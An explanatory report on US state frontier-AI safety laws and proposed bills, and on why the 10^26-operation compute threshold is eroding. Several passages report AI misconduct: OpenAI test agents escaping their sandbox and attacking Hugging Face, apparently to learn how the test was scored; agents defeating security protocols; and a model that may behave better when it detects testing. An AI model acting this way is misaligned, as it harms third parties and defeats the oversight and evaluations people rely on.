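Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener kept the vetoed bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models. Since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and to follow their own rules. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

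### Who counts as a frontier developer

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model that only predicts protein shapes would therefore probably be exempt, however much compute its developer used.

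The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model can cross the threshold after pre-training, as in the EU. Legislators did not mention synthetic data, which the European Commission addressed in its guidelines, so Californian developers have more room to choose whether to count it.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it has used, or intends to use, that much compute. This wording apparently exempts most companies that adapt other developers' models. Suppose a legal software company uses 2.4 × 10^23 operations to fine-tune a model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26. The finished model is well above the threshold, but the software company used only a tiny part of the compute, so the duties stay with the original developer. In the European Union,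 a company normally takes over a provider's duties once it adds a third of the original compute.

Unlike Biden's order and the EU's AI Act, SB 53 does not require developers to report that they are training a model, so California makes little use of developers' ability to estimate compute in advance. For many frontier developers, the first document the law requires is a report published on the day they release the model.

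The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. This revenue test replaced SB 1047's $100 million minimum for training costs. It covers a small AI laboratory owned by a large corporation, but not a start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors and sold very little, even if the start-up trains one of the world's most capable models.

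### What California requires

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has four main duties:

- publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
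- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith
- not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers or violations of the law

A small developer can meet the first duty in a page or two, and the model cards that companies already publish are acceptable. Only large developers have to include safety test results in the transparency report.

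Large developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covers cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's or user's control.

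The company explains in the framework how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The framework must also cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

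California thus uses compute to decide who must have a framework but lets each company choose its own capability thresholds. This is close to what Anthropic had proposed for SB 1047. SB 53 also turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, since the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. A developer may still weaken its framework or drop a safety commitment, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to do this quietly.

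California's whistleblower rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a danger has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. If a covered employee shows that a protected warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

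### Penalties and the annual review

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €500 million is €15 million. The California penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under SB 53.

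The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Newsom's expert group had proposed the same three criteria for any threshold. The department must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere and follow a federal definition where this is consistent with the law's purposes.

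However, the department can only recommend changes to the Legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute figures. Under SB 53, the threshold of 10^26 stays in force until a new law changes it, even if the department reports that the figure no longer identifies the most advanced models. The Legislature anticipated part of this problem and wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

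### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, had written a bill much closer to SB 1047. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores's bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered "distilled" models, smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

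Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. New York governors can also negotiate "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs a bill after legislative leaders agree to pass specific changes to it later. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on these terms on 19 December 2025. The signed text still contained the original cost test, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The legislature finished passing the amendment on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Because the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, no developer had to comply with the original version.

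| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, plus distilled models | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | Over $500 million | None | $500 million |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
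| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | Replaced before taking effect | 1 January 2027 |

Most of the amended Act copies SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the transparency reports and the frameworks for large developers, but Bores preserved the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore cannot delay its report by prolonging an internal investigation.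 Companies may also follow New York's deadline in both states, since a company that has already told one regulator gains little by waiting another 12 days to tell the other.

New York also requires a form of registration. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, certain owners and contacts for the government. The Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and can charge a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. Listed companies also share the cost of the new office, so its budget depends less on the state's general funds.

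A public list will let journalists, competitors and the regulator see which companies are missing. Each company still calculates its own compute and decides whether to file, so a company may wrongly conclude that the law does not cover it. California has no equivalent list.

New York's most important addition may be the department's power to make rules. The department can require further reports or publications without new legislation, while California's Office of Emergency Services has no such general power. DWT notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, so it has experience turning a short statute into detailed requirements. Its rules could make the New York law considerably stricter than California's, but the 10^26 threshold is in the statute and the department can only recommend updating it.

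Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. Bores removed them before the bill passed, and his office believed that New York's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. The Act exempts universities engaged in academic research and applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. MultiState suggests that this geographical limit could help the state defend the law under the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts state interference with interstate trade.

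### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois became the third state with such a law when it enacted SB 315, which also uses the threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey groups the three states' laws together because all of them rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to a Carnegie Endowment study of November 2026, California's law served as a template for both New York and Illinois. The Illinois law does not bring back the release ban that both Newsom and Hochul had rejected.

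### Why these laws passed after SB 1047 failed

The new laws required much less of developers. SB 1047 would have required annual audits, the ability to shut a model down and identity checks on large cloud customers, none of which SB 53 requires. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes the final requirements as narrower than those in earlier proposals. The Legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. A company that already published a good framework had little to lose from a law that made its competitors do the same, which may help explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

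SB 53 was also easier for Wiener to defend politically, because he was rebuilding it around the "trust, but verify" approach of the governor's expert group. He announced the change on 9 July 2025 in a statement titled *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

The Legislature's votes on SB 53 and SB 1047 differed less than the governor's decisions on them. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025), and had passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16. The final Senate votes were almost the same, at 29 to 8 for SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and 30 to 9 for SB 1047. The Senate had passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, before Wiener added most of the transparency duties.

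Several observers emphasise the lack of federal law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as filling a void left by Congress, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes a similar point about the stalled debate in Washington. The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) adds that SB 53 came after Congress had failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. A moratorium could have made such state bills pointless.

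Federal inaction cannot be the main explanation, though, because Congress had not passed a general AI law in 2024 either, and Newsom still vetoed SB 1047. Trump's revocation of Biden's order did widen the gap in federal regulation. New York provides better evidence that the content of the bills mattered. Congress had still not passed a general AI law when New York's governor received a bill with a release ban and fines of up to $30 million, and she insisted on something close to SB 53.

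Industry lobbying helped produce this outcome in both states. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that tech companies' lobbying had weakened SB 53 and that the final law dropped safety and liability provisions. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) attributed the cuts to the RAISE Act to industry pressure. Developers had a large influence on the form regulation took in 2025, though they did not defeat it as they had in 2024.

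### California's first year of enforcement

Outsiders know little about how well developers have complied with SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services keeps incident reports and assessments of internal risk confidential, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. The office's first annual summary of incidents, with companies' names removed, is due from 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced a penalty under the law. This could mean that companies have complied, that the state has not found violations, or that the law does not cover the worst incidents.

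There is good reason to suspect the last of these. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that examined SB 53, wrote in December 2026 that it was unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had to be reported. In her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), she complains that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports.

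The uncertainty comes from SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Someone could therefore steal the weights without creating a duty to report the theft. Other harm counts if a catastrophic risk has materialised, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

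A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This duty applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company whose agents broke out of a test environment and into someone else's computers could argue that neither condition was met. The EU's duty to report serious incidents is broader, and OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident.

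The two main studies of the law nevertheless support its basic design. In AEI's study, Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. On this view, the lack of fixed safety standards is a strength because the state holds companies to commitments they can update as the technology develops.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie study, puts more weight on what California still has to build. Legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The study presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma, because the evidence that the law forces companies to disclose can guide stricter laws later. But the study also concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents, and that the state must prepare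 for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems fully automate AI research.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, is likely to be sympathetic to SB 53 because he helped lead the expert group behind it and has since joined Anthropic. This makes the paper's criticism of incident reporting more telling. If the law exists mainly to produce evidence, a definition that may have excluded the most alarming incident of 2026 is a serious failure. Bailey's case against detailed rules is compatible with a broader reporting duty, because the state can learn about more incidents without telling companies how to build their models.

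California has begun to add the outside checks that SB 53 lacks. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports that Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. In the same November statement, Newsom recommended going much further, with mandatory standards and a power to shut down dangerous models.

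### AB 1, a stricter version of SB 53

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*, the bill would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. The new threshold would match the EU's and cover many more models, including capable ones that current law does not cover.

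AB 1 would also replace the $500 million revenue test, defining a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This developer-based threshold would cover well-funded start-ups that escape SB 53's main duties because they have few sales. It would also soften the effect of the lower compute threshold, since a fairly small company that became a frontier developer by paying for a 10^25 run would have only the lighter duties unless it spent far more on research.

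The bill would change the following duties:

| Subject | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 24 hours |
| Reporting an imminent risk to life | Within 24 hours | Within one hour |
| Incidents covered | Mostly those with deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm | Also losses of control like those of summer 2026 |
| Risk assessment | Large developers follow their own frameworks | Developers must assess models before internal use and before release |
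| Outside oversight of large developers | They describe their use of third parties | The state assigns evaluators to work inside the company |
| Emergency powers | None | Orders to suspend a model's training, use or release |

The embedded evaluators would change the law most outside emergencies. Under SB 53, the state mainly reads what companies choose to write about their own models, while an evaluator inside a company could compare those documents with what the company does. The Office of Emergency Services would issue the emergency orders, which would go beyond even SB 1047. Under that bill, the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction to shut a model down.

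Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring AB 1 with two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Secure AI Project. Mowshowitz adds that the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author. With that support, the bill starts in a stronger position than SB 1047 did in 2024.

### SB 27 and limits on research compute

The other laws use training compute only to determine which developers have duties, but Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would also limit how much of their compute the largest developers may use for AI research. Becker introduced the bill on 7 December with Bonta, who is also sponsoring it, and they presented it as a way to set "speed limits" for AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

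*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two main limits, both due to start on 1 April 2027. They would apply to a "very large frontier developer", defined as one that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion, including compute and staff pay, on frontier AI research in the past 12 months.

The first limit is a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to frontier research, including training runs, experiments and AI agents that do research. Becker has left the percentage blank. Suppose the Legislature sets it at 40 per cent, and a company uses 60 of its 100 units of compute for research. The company could cut its research to 40 units, or it could keep all 60 by expanding its total to 150 units and using the other 90 to serve customers or improve safety. A fixed percentage would therefore slow research sharply at first,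 but a company that kept buying chips could still increase its research every year.

Becker would also impose a waiting period before a company could use a new model to speed up its own research. The period, whose length is also blank, would start when the developer last changed the model's weights. Until it ended, the developer could sell access to the model, evaluate it, train it further or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement by making developers wait before using each generation of models to help build the next.

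From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits on the pace of development or require a minimum share of compute for safety. Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute. For a violation, a court could issue an injunction or impose a daily fine, which would be the higher of $1 million and a share of worldwide revenue that has not been set.

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsors, which gives their criticisms of the draft more weight. They are most worried about the exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Algorithms may already improve so fast that a new model below the threshold could outperform the older, larger models that a company is allowed to use after the waiting period. A developer could then do its research with efficient small models and largely avoid both limits. This is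 the usual weakness of a training-compute threshold, and the bill would give companies a strong reason to exploit it.

Enforcement would also be difficult. Each developer could choose its own method of counting operations, and a company with several kinds of chip could assign them to make its research share look as small as possible. The bill does not require independent verification of the compute reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Start-ups could also do research with a large developer's newest model and pass the results back to the developer. Becker could fix some of these problems by prescribing one way of counting and starting verification earlier, but the state would still need far more access to companies' data centres than it has under SB 53.

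Mowshowitz endorses both bills and lists several researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed them, speaking for themselves and not their employers. One OpenAI employee who liked AB 1 had doubts about a cap based on shares of compute. Legislators also introduced more drastic measures on the same day, including SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that one package would temporarily halt self-improving AI.

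As of 9 December 2026, AB 1 and SB 27 are only proposals. Both have to pass the Assembly and the Senate, and the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Californian laws normally take effect the January after they pass, so to meet its April deadline SB 27 would have to pass as an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds majority in each house. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who supports new AI rules, would probably decide whether to sign or veto the bills, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

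## Capable models that fell below the US threshold in 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. State laws set their threshold for general models at 10^26 operations, so some of the best models on the market can fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model. California's legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27 three days after the disclosure.

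Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added the same day that outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind Claude and that many of the models took far less than 10^26. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Those models therefore fall below the threshold even under California's method, which counts training after the first run.

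Kaplan also predicted that even a developer that put no limits on its own research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, according to a detailed Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If Kaplan is right, a law with a 10^26 threshold could eventually cover few new models or none, even as companies buy more chips every year. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the total compute used for one model no longer shows how much a company uses overall.

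Anthropic had described a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it supported SB 53, McCandlish said in remarks reported by IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 the company has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for proposing a rule likely to burden it more than its rivals. But the extra burden may be small, since Anthropic has already signed the European code of practice for models above 10^25, and disclosing its training compute also advertises its efficiency.

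Anthropic did not name the models below the threshold or give a compute figure for any model. It said only that "most" were below, so its largest models may have exceeded 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on backslashN's post, thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably did, while several Opus models did not. Anthropic also did not say whether it counted the compute used to generate synthetic data, and it has no access to other developers' figures.

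The disclosure casts doubt on outside estimates too. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, which is at least three times too high if they fell below the threshold. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, could also be too high. Journalists and regulators who rely on such estimates cannot be confident about which companies the American laws cover.

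Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because training a single model with more than 10^26 operations is enough to qualify. It would still have to publish and follow a safety framework. But the law requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model above the threshold, so Anthropic would not have had to publish one for most of the year's Claude models.

### The Hugging Face attack and SB 53

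In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says they breached the platform's systems within hours, and cites a Bloomberg report that three models took part. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

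Californians learned about the attack from OpenAI and from outside investigators whom it had given access. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly to what it knew. A mandatory report to the state would not have depended on such an agreement.

McCandlish said the incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold. This may be true, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI does not appear to have published the training compute of the models involved. Even for a frontier model, SB 53 requires a developer to report an event only if it meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

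By September, the state had concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The attack injured nobody and began in an evaluation, and the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident excludes most such events. Bauer-Kahan still called the question unclear in December, although the office had already answered it.

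California would therefore have to change both the threshold and the definition to be sure of hearing about a similar attack. A developer could still stay silent if the state lowered the threshold to 10^25 but kept the present definition. If the state broadened the definition but kept the threshold at 10^26, the duty to report would depend on a compute figure that only the developer knows. AB 1 would change both. It would also reduce the number of deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic from more than 50 to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The lower casualty number alone would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, so the bill's separate duty to report losses of control matters more here.

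The Californian review that McCandlish cited is probably *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency published in November. Governor Newsom had started the work in September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which refers to AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. Four outside experts advised the agency, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the philosopher Rob Reich. In its summary of the recommendations, the office of the Governor of California lists wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, but no compute figure. If standards applied to every company, the compute threshold would no longer determine which companies have the most basic duties.

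In 2025, California legislators considered covering smaller models in SB 53 but narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to a State Assembly analysis. They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. The gap in coverage that became visible in 2026 resulted partly from concessions made to pass the law.

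### Why models need less training compute

Developers have found several ways to get more capability from each operation, and some ways to add capability without any further training.

**Algorithmic efficiency** is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. It improves when researchers find better model designs, cleaner data or training methods that waste fewer operations. Kaplan credits these improvements with most of the recent growth in capability. McCandlish expects them to come faster as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs grow little.

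Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable after its initial training. Kaplan compares pretraining loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal index. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. AECI combines many tests of the finished model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
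| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models had almost the same loss, but the last scored more than ten points higher than the first. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with barely any improvement in loss, and it beat GPT-4.5, which had clearly better initial training. The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses are comparable only within each company. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also cautions that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones.

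These comparisons do not show how many operations the reinforcement learning took. SB 53 counts those operations, so moving work to reinforcement learning helps a developer stay below the threshold only if an operation there adds more capability than one used for initial training. Progress sped up at about the time companies adopted reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning contributed, but companies were also improving their data and hardware in the same period.

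**Distillation** lets a developer benefit from the compute already spent on a stronger model. Suppose a company takes the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples and uses it to write 10 trillion tokens of training data. It then trains a new model with 100 billion parameters on that data:

Training the new model: 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Generating the data: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

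Training the new model alone took less computation than the European threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company would normally add the computation used to generate the data, which brings the total to 1.4 × 10^25 operations and puts the model above the threshold. It would not add the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model. By any of these counts, the new model is far below the 10^26 threshold in American state law, although it may have inherited much of the larger model's ability.

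**Compute used to run a model** does not count towards a training threshold, even if a company lets the model reason for longer or runs many copies of it on one problem. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it generates. A thousand agents that each generate a million tokens would use 2 × 10^20 operations, which is 1/500,000 of the US threshold of 10^26. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and a regulator who knew only the models' training compute would have had no reason to expect that many.

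### How fast the threshold could erode

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could reach today's 10^26 level of ability after three years with:

10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

This amount of compute is a twentieth of the European threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. At that rate, the cost would fall to roughly $325,000, which many universities could afford, and cheaper chips could reduce it further.

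The Institute for Law and AI cites a slower rate, equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. Three years contain four such doublings, so the requirement would fall sixteenfold, to about 6 × 10^24. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 13, and legislators who choose a fixed figure are in effect assuming that one of the two rates is right.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Researchers estimate efficiency by comparing the compute used by an old and a new model of similar ability. Some models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, may have used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker algorithms. Comparing a newer, efficient model with one of these makes progress look much faster than comparing only the most efficient models of each year. A distilled model can also make progress look faster than it is, because its developer first needed a model that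 took a lot of compute to train.

The past rate also may not continue. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) examine figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on a private sample of its own code. The models' log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. More compute, better data and better algorithms could all have contributed, so the change doesn't measure efficiency alone. METR also found no comparable acceleration in tests of the finished models. Lower prediction error therefore seems to have become a less reliable sign of greater ability, so a three-year projection is little more than an illustration.

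### Sara Hooker's objection of 2024

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, anticipated much of this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In one of Hooker's examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger open model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the standard formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training Llama took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many. Hooker argued that scaling laws predict a model's error on text much better than they predict particular abilities, and that governments had not justified the thresholds they chose. If governments insisted on using thresholds, Hooker wanted these to adjust automatically, for example by covering a top percentile of each year's models, and to be combined with other measures of risk.

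Heim and Koessler replied that a first filter can be imprecise. Supporters of thresholds could also argue that better algorithms help everyone, including the companies with the most chips, so the largest training runs should still produce the most capable models. Small models would reach the same abilities later, giving society time to study the risks and prepare.

Anthropic's disclosure weakens this defence but doesn't refute it. Compute may still rank models fairly well within one company. If Nesov is right that Mythos and Fable took more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic's strongest models are also its largest. But Hooker was right that one fixed number would not keep separating frontier models from the rest. The threshold chosen in 2023 to sit above every existing model stopped doing so within three years.

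The percentile rule would have handled the fall in training compute better than the 10^26-operation threshold has, because its cutoff moves with the market. But a developer could not know before training whether its model would be in the top group, since that would depend on what competitors trained that year. Regulators would also need compute figures from every company, including those below the cutoff.

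### What other tests would cover

The candidates for replacing 10^26 can be compared on four imaginary developers:

| Developer | Training above 10^26 | Training above 10^25 | More than $100 million a year on AI research | Capability test | Cluster above 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large laboratory trains a leading model with 6 × 10^25 operations on 120,000 H100 chips at one site | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the model exists | Yes |
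| The same laboratory divides those chips among ten sites | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the model exists | No |
| A start-up with a $30 million budget distils a dangerous model with 6 × 10^24 operations | No | No | No | Yes, once the model exists | No |
| A company with a $40 million budget trains a mediocre model with 2 × 10^25 operations | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The present American threshold covers none of them.

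Lowering the threshold to 10^25 is the easiest fix, because legislators need to change only one number. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now supports changing the threshold so that more companies must write safety plans and report incidents. But the fix would be temporary, since a tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress at sixfold annual gains, and about two and a half years at the slower rate. The lower threshold would also cover companies like the one with the mediocre model. That matters little if they only have to send a notice and publish a short report, but much more if they have to pay for outside evaluators.

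A spending test doesn't have to keep up with algorithmic progress, because research still uses huge amounts of compute even when each training run needs less. SB 53 already has a revenue test, but a company must also train a model above 10^26 operations to be covered, so a rich laboratory that kept every run below that threshold would escape both tests. AB 1 has the same structure, with a lower compute threshold and a spending test, so it could eventually have the same problem. Legislators could avoid this by covering any developer that meets either test. The main remaining gap would then be a start-up that has a dangerous model but meets neither test.

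In the Carnegie study of SB 53, Ziosi et al. consider the choice of which companies to cover one of the most important design choices in the law's early years. Anthropic and OpenAI are easy to classify under almost any developer-based test, but companies that distil or modify other developers' models are harder, because a small budget is not evidence that their products are harmless.

Only a capability test covers the start-up. Kaplan favours testing finished models over limiting pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November as a way for laboratories to slow down together. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Developers could also make their loss look worse with little harm to sales, for instance by changing how they end the training run, because customers do not buy a model for its loss. To look worse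 on a broad capability test, a company would have to sell a weaker product or deceive the evaluators.

Kaplan adds that a limit on initial training alone would encourage laboratories to use heavy reinforcement learning on small models, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, the small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better as a result. SB 53 counts both initial training and reinforcement learning, so it creates less of this incentive than a limit on loss would.

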